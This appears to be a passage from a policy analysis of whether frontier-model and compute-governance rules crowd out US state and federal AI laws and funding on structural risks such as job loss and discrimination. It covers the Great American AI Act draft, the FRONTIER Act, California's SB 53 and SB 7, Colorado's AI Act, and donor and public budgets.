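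Many proposals also rely on compute thresholds, and proposals make up a good part of AGORA. According to the newsletter's account of the update, 44% of the archive's documents of legally binding types are enacted, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposals. A defunct bill therefore counts as much as a law in the overall rankings. Someone who reads only about bills could greatly overestimate how common compute thresholds are in law.

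With only five compute rules in the archive, it is hard to blame them for its thin coverage of structural risk. Removing all five would free up very little legal text. They could still have displaced other work in the legislatures that passed them, and counting documents can't rule that out.

A count of statutes also leaves out what governments do without new legislation. Export controls on chips affect far more compute than any state law, and officials can change them by regulation. The Trump administration opposes state laws on frontier AI but has restricted or delayed some cutting-edge models on national security grounds, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026).

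### State bills and laws by subject

State legislatures are a better comparison because they write most of the American AI laws that bind private companies. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data policy, sorted 210 state bills from 2025 with consequences for industry. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, gives a broader count of enacted laws. It found 136 by 21 November, from 1,136 bills.

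| Subject | Share of 2025 bills (Gluck and colleagues) | Laws enacted in 2025 (MultiState) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 2.9% | 1, before New York's in December |
| Chatbots | 3.8% | 5 |
| Employment | 9.6% | None among laws that bind private firms |
| High-risk automated decisions | 11.7% | No broad anti-discrimination law |
| Government use | 14.6% | 19 that bind only the public sector |
| Deepfakes | No separate category | 65 |

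The two columns come from different sets of bills, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful success rate. The choice of tracker also greatly affects the count of deepfake laws. They make up nearly half of MultiState's laws, mostly because states have made it a crime or a civil wrong to create or share certain fake images. Gluck and colleagues concentrate on duties for industry, so their count leaves out much of this legislation.

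Only 2.9% of the 210 bills, or six or seven, covered frontier models, while more than 20 covered employment. A separate "AI safety" category, for bills on matters like safety testing and whistleblowers, adds 5.4%, but the combined 8.3% is still less than the share for employment. Gluck and colleagues reproduce a wider count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which put about 50 of 1,033 AI bills (4.8%) under effects on labour and employment.

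The enacted laws look worse for structural risk. California and New York enacted two of the six or seven frontier bills, while none of MultiState's 26 laws with duties for private companies deals specifically with hiring, dismissal or monitoring at work. California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decisions, but it didn't become law. Two of the 26 laws address a different structural problem, the use of shared pricing software to weaken competition. The California law covers prices generally, and the New York law covers rents.

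The number of bills is also a poor measure of how much work each one took. MultiState calls SB 53 the year's most high-profile piece of legislation, whereas a bill against sexual deepfakes may pass with hardly any argument. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each of the seven frontier bills took 20 times as much staff time as each of the other 203 bills. Frontier models would then account for about 3% of the bills but about 41% of the staff time spent on AI legislation (140 of 343 units).

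Laws differ just as much in what they require. Of MultiState's 136 laws, 110 put no duties on private developers or on businesses that use AI, and some only set up a study group or allow tests of self-driving cars. Counting such laws can show what legislators noticed, but not whether the laws protected anyone.

In 2026 the gap between frontier models and other subjects widened. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. States had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. On frontier models, Illinois had passed its bill and was about to enact it, and Connecticut had adopted only the whistleblower protections. Engine, a group that speaks for start-ups, likewise found chatbots far ahead of every other category in *As the state AI patchwork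 grows in 2026* (2026).

States also enacted 28 laws on data centres in those six months. Counting these as compute governance gives a much larger total, but they mostly concern electricity bills, water, planning and tax breaks. Few people would cite them as examples of concern about extinction distracting legislators.

### Before and after 2023

Warnings of catastrophe became prominent in 2023, so a fair test would compare coverage of structural risk before and after that year. The MIT rankings and the analysis of 147 federal enactments both pool documents from the whole period, so neither can show whether structural risks had a larger share of coverage in 2021 than they have now.

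MultiState counted 99 state AI laws from 635 bills in 2024. Both totals rose in 2025, and the number of bills rose faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private companies. In 2024 the laws focused on AI that makes important decisions about people, as in Colorado's broad law against algorithmic discrimination. By 2025 they covered many more subjects, including chatbots, health care and frontier models. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) also describes a shift from comprehensive laws to narrower ones.

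Broad use-based rules then weakened further. Colorado postponed its law in 2025 and cut it back heavily in 2026, and Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Over the same period, state frontier laws went from none to three. A critic could fairly cite this timing as evidence of crowding out.

Colorado, however, had enacted no frontier law by July 2026, so no such law took the place of its discrimination rules. California did enact one, SB 53, and also passed seven of the 25 other 2025 laws that MultiState found to impose duties on private companies. Those seven cover companion chatbots, pricing software and legal liability for harm that AI causes, among other things. But California's legislature passes many laws on most subjects, so it might have passed even more on AI and work without SB 53.

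## Whether frontier-model rules are traded against other AI laws

Frontier-model rules could also weaken other AI laws through bargaining, even if legislators care about every risk as much as before. Legislators who want safety duties for the largest developers could give up other AI laws in exchange. In Washington, the laws at stake are mostly state laws, which Congress can remove through preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

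Suppose 45 of a chamber's 100 members want to override state AI laws, 45 want to keep them, and 10 care mostly about AI-assisted weapons. A bill that only overrode state laws would fail by 55 votes to 45. If its sponsors add safety tests for frontier models, the ten may vote for it. The bill would then pass, and states would lose their rules on hiring software, for example. In this case, frontier rules would have crowded out other AI law. But if the override had enough votes from the start, the states would have lost their rules anyway. The ten members could also insist that the bill override only state laws on frontier safety, and then the hiring rules would survive.

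### Preemption without frontier rules

The first big push against state AI laws offered no frontier rules in exchange. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have overridden every state AI law that was not generally applicable and put essentially nothing in its place. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, said that even after this defeat, preempting state AI laws remained a top priority for the AI industry and the Trump administration.

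The White House tried again in March 2026 with a framework for legislation that would override most state laws on both the use and the development of AI. A guide from the law firm Kilpatrick, *Big Headlines, Modest Impact*, found few new restrictions in the framework apart from those on children's use. Another firm's guide, Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026), named Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and California's frontier-model law, SB 53, as possible targets. The administration was therefore prepared to remove both kinds of law, rather than trying to protect frontier laws at the expense of discrimination laws.

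This history suggests that opposition from industry and the White House is the main reason state laws are under threat. But preemption had failed on its own, so its supporters had a reason to look for something to offer in return.

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that she was motivated by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft in the House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), to collect comments before introducing a bill.

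The draft's frontier duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire government-licensed auditors to check on them twice a year. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests AI models, would run the system with $100 million a year, up from $15 million. Bullock considers this the best publicly proposed federal framework for frontier AI, mainly because the Commerce Department could write detailed rules that no state agency has the staff to write.

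The draft defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, but leaves out their condition that the harm come from a single incident. An unsupervised model that stole $11 from each of 100 million people in separate thefts could therefore count, because the total would exceed the $1 billion threshold. Mass job loss still would not count, because the harm must come through a weapon, a cyberattack, a serious crime or a loss of control.

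Auditors would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Lower costs for employers could presumably count as a benefit, but the wages their former workers lose would not count as catastrophic risk. A model could therefore look better in this comparison because it replaces people.

The draft does deal with work elsewhere. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, its workforce title would:

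- require employers to say in layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor, and to estimate the share of job losses it caused
- have the Labor Department forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, two, four and eight years ahead
- set up a research hub on AI and work, and add questions about AI to federal surveys
- commission a study of aid for workers displaced by AI, and a report on options such as unemployment insurance and tax changes

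This is more than any of the state frontier laws offers on structural risk, and much of it resembles the measurement that Kulveit and colleagues recommend. But nearly all of it only produces information. The main new duty on employers is to file layoff notices, which builds on an existing law that generally applies only to employers with at least 100 workers and to layoffs of at least 50. If thousands of firms each replaced a dozen invoice clerks, most would not have to file a notice. A study of an aid programme for displaced workers would be due within a year, but the programme itself is not guaranteed.

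### What the draft would override

For three years, no state could have a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". This clause is much broader than the federal duties because it has no compute threshold and is not limited to catastrophic risk. It would cover a 10^22 FLOP model from a university as well as a frontier model. A state could therefore lose a rule about small models or everyday harms and get no federal rule in its place.

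The draft exempts laws of general application, lawsuits under common law, and rules on anything that happens once a model is deployed, including its use. A Q&A from Trahan's office says that civil rights, labour and workplace protections, copyright and consumer privacy laws would survive. It names two Californian laws that would not. One requires developers of any size to summarise their training data, and part of the other requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. It also says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

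On the sponsors' reading, the bargain would do little direct harm to existing structural measures. States could still require employers to tell workers about automated decisions, or tax firms that automate. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper also expected many state AI laws to be unaffected, including those on companion chatbots.

Bullock thinks the effect would be wider, because "development" includes setting a model's training goals and testing it before release. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. In similar cases, courts have looked at what a state law does in practice, regardless of its stated target. For example, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only federal law could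 do. By the same reasoning, a rule for companies that use AI could be preempted if the only realistic way to obey it is to train the model differently.

On this basis he expects the draft to override Colorado's current law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy rules on the same subject. He is less sure about state laws on chatbots and children. This is a forecast, and the exemption for deployed models gives a state a decent argument against it. But the uncertainty alone could discourage states, since they would probably hesitate to spend money defending a law they might lose.

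He worries even more about laws that states have not yet written but would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029. Losing those laws would matter a good deal for structural risk, because few existing state laws deal with it. A state that wanted to require frontier developers to forecast job losses before releasing a model would probably have to wait until the override expired.

### Who opposed the bargain

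The leaders of two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants, gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws for nothing. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the federal government had the staff to enforce it. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, saying it did not meet "the enormity" of the moment, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

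Several organisations worried about catastrophic AI risk opposed the draft, which suggests they were not willing to trade away other people's protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, had run advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. It warned in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) that the draft would freeze laws protecting children, workers and consumers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the preemption. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he told Roll Call. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thought the draft as written would do more harm than good.

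They opposed the draft partly because of how many state laws it might override. Bullock thinks most of the AI safety community would support it, or at least stop opposing it, if it clearly overrode only the states' frontier laws. That version would replace state frontier rules with federal ones and leave labour and discrimination law alone. It could still disappoint unions that want Congress to do more about work, but it would not take away state laws they already have.

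The industry was divided too. OpenAI published its own plan two days before the draft came out. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the plan's main idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objected that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. If the industry's largest developers can accept frontier duties and its other members mainly want to be rid of state laws, a bargain between the two is plausible. Industry would still be the one seeking that bargain, and would accept frontier rules to get it.

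### The narrower bill in July

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It keeps the published plans, audits and incident reports, and lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It also restores the single-incident condition to the definition of catastrophic risk.

The new preemption clause covers only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States may still regulate how companies use AI and pass laws to protect children from it. The table shows how each text would probably affect five kinds of state rule, based on its wording.

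| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employers must tell workers about automated decisions | Survives | Survives |
| Developers must summarise their training data | Overridden | Probably survives |
| Makers of hiring software must test it for bias before release | Probably overridden | Probably survives |
| Frontier developers must forecast job losses before release | Probably overridden | Probably survives |
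| Frontier developers must publish plans for catastrophic risk | Overridden | Overridden |

The entries for bias tests and job forecasts are the least certain. The July bill protects state rules on the use of AI only if they put no substantive duties on developers' training, testing or release of models. A developer might argue that this condition makes both rules invalid. The better reading is that they survive, because the bill overrides nothing outside its three subjects and neither rule is about catastrophic risk.

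Other changes were less favourable to structural work. The override no longer expires after three years, and the workforce title is gone. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the broader June framework, so the labour provisions could return in another bill. For now, this is a small but real case of sponsors putting frontier safety ahead of work on jobs, although the dropped provisions were mostly studies and forecasts.

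Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases and credited the changes to feedback on the draft. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the response from Americans for Responsible Innovation, was cooler. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats had also objected to the draft, so it is hard to say whose feedback mattered most, but pressure from AI safety groups at least pushed towards keeping other state laws.

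### The Senate talks and where the bargain stands

In September, senators were discussing a stronger version of the trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a release, subject to challenge in court. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether the override would cover all of them or only those on frontier safety. For structural risk, the scope of the override matters more than how strict the federal duties are.

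The talks also show the reverse, a present harm taking committee time from other business. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had cancelled a session to amend and vote on legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. He then hoped to take up the other business in the autumn.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee in September. The bill would override state rules on its three subjects, even those stricter than the federal rules.

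Congress has not yet enacted the proposed federal bargain. The proposal is good evidence that frontier-model rules can be traded for preemption, because adding them won Democratic sponsors for an idea that had just lost in the Senate by 98 votes. The evidence that such a deal must override other AI laws is weaker, since the sponsors narrowed the override within seven weeks.

### SB 53 and SB 7 in California

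The two kinds of bill can be compared in California, where both reached the same governor within weeks. Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's frontier law, on 29 September 2025 and vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 13 October. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers of automated systems used in decisions about hiring, pay or discipline, and would have barred them from relying on such a system alone to discipline or dismiss someone.

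In his veto message, Newsom agreed that employers' use of these systems could harm workers. But he thought the restrictions on employers were too broad, and that the notice requirements were unfocused and would apply even to businesses using harmless tools. He also said the state should see how well its privacy agency's newly adopted rules on automated decisions worked before adding a law. He did not mention frontier models.

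Employer opposition seems a simpler explanation than a trade for the two bills' different outcomes. California's labour federation sponsored SB 7, and the California Chamber of Commerce led a wide coalition of employers against it. SB 53 put its main duties on a handful of AI companies, one of which, Anthropic, had endorsed it. Signing SB 53 neither helped nor hurt a supermarket chain that opposed SB 7, so Newsom could not have used the frontier bill to bargain much with the employers who mattered most.

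CSIS found a similar pattern among frontier-model bills, where the most demanding state proposals failed and modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Business opposition therefore seems to weaken both frontier-model rules and other AI laws, and SB 53 passed partly because it required little that large developers were not already doing.

The previous year provides a rough check. In 2024 Newsom vetoed California's stronger frontier bill, SB 1047, so a workplace bill had no frontier law to compete with. AB 2930, a bill on automated decisions in employment, still failed in the legislature that August. One year is weak evidence, and Newsom may have felt in 2025 that one contentious AI law was enough, but neither his stated reasons nor the public lobbying record supports that.

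The June federal draft would have overridden some of the privacy rules he relied on, if Bullock is right about it. California could then have lost the workplace bill because those rules existed, and lost some of the rules to a federal law about frontier models.

### The retreat from Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law was the broadest American attempt to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but said he worried about its effect on the technology industry. At a special session in August 2025, legislators tried to rewrite it, but talks broke down over how to divide responsibility between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them. Legislators then postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June. Before that date, they replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less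 onerous and friendlier to business.

Frontier rules explain very little of the delay and rewrite of Colorado's AI law, since the state had no frontier law and the dispute was over costs and liability for ordinary businesses. Industry opposition, a reluctant governor and the difficulty of assigning blame for a biased decision are enough to explain both. Federal hostility may have added to the pressure in 2026, but the administration was also threatening California's frontier law.

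Frontier rules could still affect Colorado's remaining protections. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have overridden SB 189, so the state could have lost even these weaker protections in exchange for audits of a few large developers. The July bill would probably leave SB 189 in place, because SB 189 deals with discrimination and not with catastrophic risk. The outcome for Colorado depends largely on which version of the override the Senate negotiators choose.

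## Where the money and staff go

Compute governance could also crowd out work on structural risk by taking money and staff from it, even if nobody traded away a law. A think tank that hires a chip specialist may not have enough money left to hire a labour economist. Grant lists and public budgets show some of these choices, but funders rarely label their spending as "compute" or "structural". They also announce money long before they spend it. A pledge is a promise to provide a total amount in the future, while a commitment is an approved grant to a particular recipient, who may wait years for the last payment.

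### Donors who worry about catastrophe

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

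The biggest grants are not for compute policy. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* reproduces the text of a much smaller grant, $11.5 million over two years, to a think tank that works on compute governance, AI standards and international governance. Even if the think tank spent all of it on compute governance, the yearly amount would be less than 2% of the $351 million. Coefficient may well pay for compute policy through other grants too.

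Some grants could count as either compute governance or structural risk work. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, is getting $68 million over three years. It is expanding its work on benchmarks and data and adding programmes on the economics of AI. Someone drafting a compute threshold and someone studying office automation might both use the results.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller but closer to compute governance. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include certifying data centres and building controls into AI hardware. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the fund recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants in 2025. Its main round in 2026 recommended $63.1 million. This included $31.2 million through a "Freedom" track, for which the fund had expected to recommend $2–4 million, and $8 million through a "Fairness" track.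 The track names suggest some interest in how AI distributes power, but they don't reliably show what each grant pays for.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. In an appeal to donors, it said it had directed over $50 million in 2025, and Manifund cites a later figure of over $60 million. Longview's AI team helped start the field of hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips that could check or limit how people use the chips. Its small public fund, which raised $1.5 million in 2025, also supported research on the wider social effects of rapid AI progress. The same advisers can therefore support both kinds of work.

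A few newer donors explicitly name structural risks. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose topics include power concentration and AI's gradual effects on social behaviour. The fund also covers international agreements and how to verify them, a subject in which compute governance is prominent.

Manifund's figures add up to about $566 million from these and similar funders in 2025, and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Some money is counted twice because one funder passes it to another, and several entries are the compiler's best guesses, but the total has probably about tripled in a year.

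### New money for work and institutions

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, could eventually outspend all of these donors. Its stake was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded only about $41 million in grants that year. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes $40.5 million of this as unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations, so that money should not count as AI safety funding.

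In 2026 the foundation announced two relevant programmes. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the one on AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The programme begins with biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. It has no separate strand for compute policy.

Siddarth and Zaremba announced the other programme in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, with an initial $250 million for measuring AI's economic effects, helping displaced workers and sharing the gains. They want to study institutional remedies such as wage-loss insurance, taxes on windfall profits and public wealth funds. They also list access to compute as a way to share the gains, so some of this money could also go to compute governance.

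The foundation considers the economic effects part of resilience, but gave them a separate programme because of the scale of the change it expects. The $250 million pledged to that programme is nearly twice the size of the resilience grants the foundation was finalising, but the comparison overstates the programme's relative size because those grants are only a first batch. The foundation has also promised $25 billion in the years ahead for resilience and curing diseases together, but has given no long-term figure for jobs.

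The OpenAI Foundation has paid out much less than it has committed. Manifund cites a report that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September 2026, against $815 million in announced commitments. By December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the foundation's tax filing. As of 1 November, it had not published a list of its resilience grants.

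The foundation also has a conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on OpenAI's value, which a tax on windfall profits might reduce. Coefficient Giving has tried to avoid the same conflict in its policy grants by donating its shares in AI companies to a malaria charity.

Ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, launched a separate coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025, with a pledge of $500 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits 500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes it as a five-year initiative on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The pledge averages $100 million a year, compared with Coefficient's $351 million in 2025. Not all of the coalition's money is for structural risk, since it also wants to protect artists' copyright and improve how schools use AI.

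The coalition's pooled fund has given out much less so far. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reported in May that year $8 million for the first recipients and $10 million set aside for an open call. The AI Now Institute got $500,000 for work that includes AI's impact on labour, and TechEquity got the same amount to hold technology companies accountable for economic harm.

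The ten foundations also make "aligned" grants from their own budgets, such as those in the MacArthur Foundation's *10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. This makes the $500 million hard to interpret, because a foundation that has supported labour groups for decades could count a grant to one of them as AI work even if it would have made the grant anyway.

### Public budgets and chip controls

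The largest public budget linked to compute governance belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports with military uses. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The bureau also controls exports of machine tools, chemicals, aircraft parts and many other goods, so only part of this money pays for controls on AI chips.

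US export controls on chips exist largely for reasons of national security and competition with China. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, it cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Members of Congress who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI can still vote to fund the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, and many probably do.

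This money would probably not have gone to structural risk otherwise, because of how Congress divides its spending. Congress funds the export bureau through the yearly bill for commerce, justice and science and the Labor Department through a bill that also covers health and education, and each bill has its own ceiling. If appropriators had refused the bureau its extra $44 million, the nearest competitors for the money would have been prosecutors, weather forecasters, space scientists and the standards institute that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Chip controls are therefore more likely to compete with model testing than with help for displaced clerks.

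CAISI is tiny by comparison, with a budget of $15 million a year, which the June House draft would have increased. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has more, and reported a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025.

The British institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best public example of a body narrowing its work. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5 million in grants for "systemic" safety, which meant protecting society and its institutions from AI's effects as well as making models safer. The first round opened that October, with £4 million for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute and said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

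A critic can reasonably call this a shift away from social harms. But the government gave security as its reason, and Britain had no compute threshold in law that could have caused the change. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for technical research that Manifund puts at over £27 million, three times the systemic grants. Companies and philanthropists contribute to that fund, so the comparison overstates how much more the government chose to spend on alignment.

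The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. The Office enforces the duties for general-purpose models, but some of its staff work on research and on encouraging firms to use AI, so the total doesn't show how many work on systemic risk. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the Office, CAISI and the British institute as small teams that need outside expertise to carry out their basic mandates.

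Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, spent over $1 million on five grants in that half-year. Two of them, worth $700,000 together, paid for tests of whether models manipulate people. The EU AI Office needs these tests to enforce its rules. Manipulation at scale is closer to a societal harm than most of what frontier-model testers look for. In this case, a law with a compute threshold created demand for work on such a harm, and private donors paid for some of it.

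Public bodies that study AI and work are newer, and their budgets are harder to estimate. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on the subject, and Britain announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit in January 2026. Labour ministries also fund job centres and unemployment benefits, which would help people who lost their jobs to AI. A ministry's ordinary budget for these is far larger than any testing institute's, but almost none of it is counted as AI spending.

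### The figures side by side

The table groups the main figures by purpose. They should not be added together, because they cover different periods and include both promises and actual budgets.

| Main subject | Funder or body | Amount and year | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, mixed | Coefficient Giving | $351M in 2025, over $1B expected in 2026 | Committed, then forecast | Coefficient Giving |
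| AI safety, mixed | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M in 2025, $63.1M in 2026 | Recommended | Manifund |
| AI safety, mixed | Longview | Over $60M in 2025 | Directed to recipients | Manifund |
| AI safety, mixed | OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130M in 2026 | Being finalised in June | Zaremba |
| Compute policy, in part | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5M over two years from 2025 | Grant recommended | Longterm Wiki |
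| Compute policy, in part | US export-control bureau | $235M in fiscal 2026 | Budget | Congress |
| Frontier-model testing | CAISI | $15M a year, as of 2026 | Budget | June House draft |
| Frontier-model testing | UK AI Security Institute | About £66M a year, as of 2025 | Budget | The institute |
| Labour, power and institutions | OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | $250M from 2026 | Pledge | Siddarth and Zaremba |
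| Labour, power and institutions, in part | Humanity AI, all partners | $500M over five years from 2025 | Pledge | MacArthur Foundation |
| Labour, power and institutions, in part | Humanity AI, pooled fund | $8M in 2026 | Awarded | Mellon Foundation |

Most of the money for structural work has only been pledged, while donors worried about catastrophe have already made large grants. The gap will narrow if the pledges turn into grants on schedule. Until then, a critic who counts only grants awarded so far will see a much bigger imbalance than a defender who counts pledges.

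### Counting the people

Staff numbers are less certain than budgets. Manifund estimates that the grantmaker Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI. It counted the 43 of Coefficient's 119 grant staff who are on AI-focused teams, then added a share of the operations and communications staff. It estimated 18 people for Longview, about half of its staff of 37. It counted only three people on the OpenAI Foundation's resilience team, the ones the foundation had publicly named.

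These people choose what to fund, but the number of researchers they support would be better evidence of displacement. Dividing a grant by the cost of employing one person gives a rough estimate. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, the $11.5 million grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would support about 29 people for two years. The grant could pay for at most that many compute specialists, since the think tank also works on standards and international agreements.

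The same method gives a very loose figure for power concentration. Beckers's €50 million is €7 million to €17 million a year, depending on how quickly the fund spends it. If the fund divided the money equally among its six topics and each person cost €150,000, it could pay for 8 to 19 people to work on power concentration. The fund has not said it will divide the money equally. The estimate also leaves out people employed elsewhere, including academics who study gradual disempowerment on a university salary.

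An accurate headcount requires deciding who works on compute governance and who works on structural risk. An economist who measures falling wages may be working on gradual disempowerment without having heard the term. A lawyer who spends two days a week on chip exports and three on competition policy belongs partly in each group. Counting only people whose job descriptions mention "disempowerment" or "compute" would miss both.

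### What the money would otherwise have done

The easiest of the three tests for crowding out is the level of funding, which has probably risen for structural work. Ten philanthropies promised $200 million for AI's present harms in 2023, Humanity AI promised $500 million two years later, and the OpenAI Foundation then added $250 million. Compute governance and AI safety grew over the same period, so their growth has not caused an outright fall in what donors promise for structural work.

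Structural work's share of the funding depends on how quickly funders pay out what they have promised. If Humanity AI spends $100 million a year, all of it counts as structural (a generous assumption), and the OpenAI Foundation spends its $250 million in a single year, structural work would get $350 million. That is 16% of a $2.2 billion total, which includes the $1.85 billion expected from AI safety funders. If the foundation spread its $250 million evenly over five years, the share would be about 7.5%. Without a comparable figure for an earlier year, such as 2022, these estimates can't show whether the share has risen or fallen.

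Donors' separate missions are a good reason to doubt that compute governance has displaced much work on structural risk. The foundations behind Humanity AI have long supported the arts, labour and democracy, and a programme officer at Mellon would not have been choosing between a humanities project and a chip registry. If Coefficient stopped paying for compute policy, the money would more likely go to alignment, biosecurity or global health than to trade unions. It raised its biosecurity grants from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026, and is expanding its work on global health and farm animals.

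Total funding is not fixed either. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says its giving rose by over 50% that year, with more than $200 million coming from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. Coefficient has also begun to look at AI's wider effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient call worth $10–30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call is small compared with $1 billion, but it suggests that a donor's concern about catastrophe can also lead it to fund other work.

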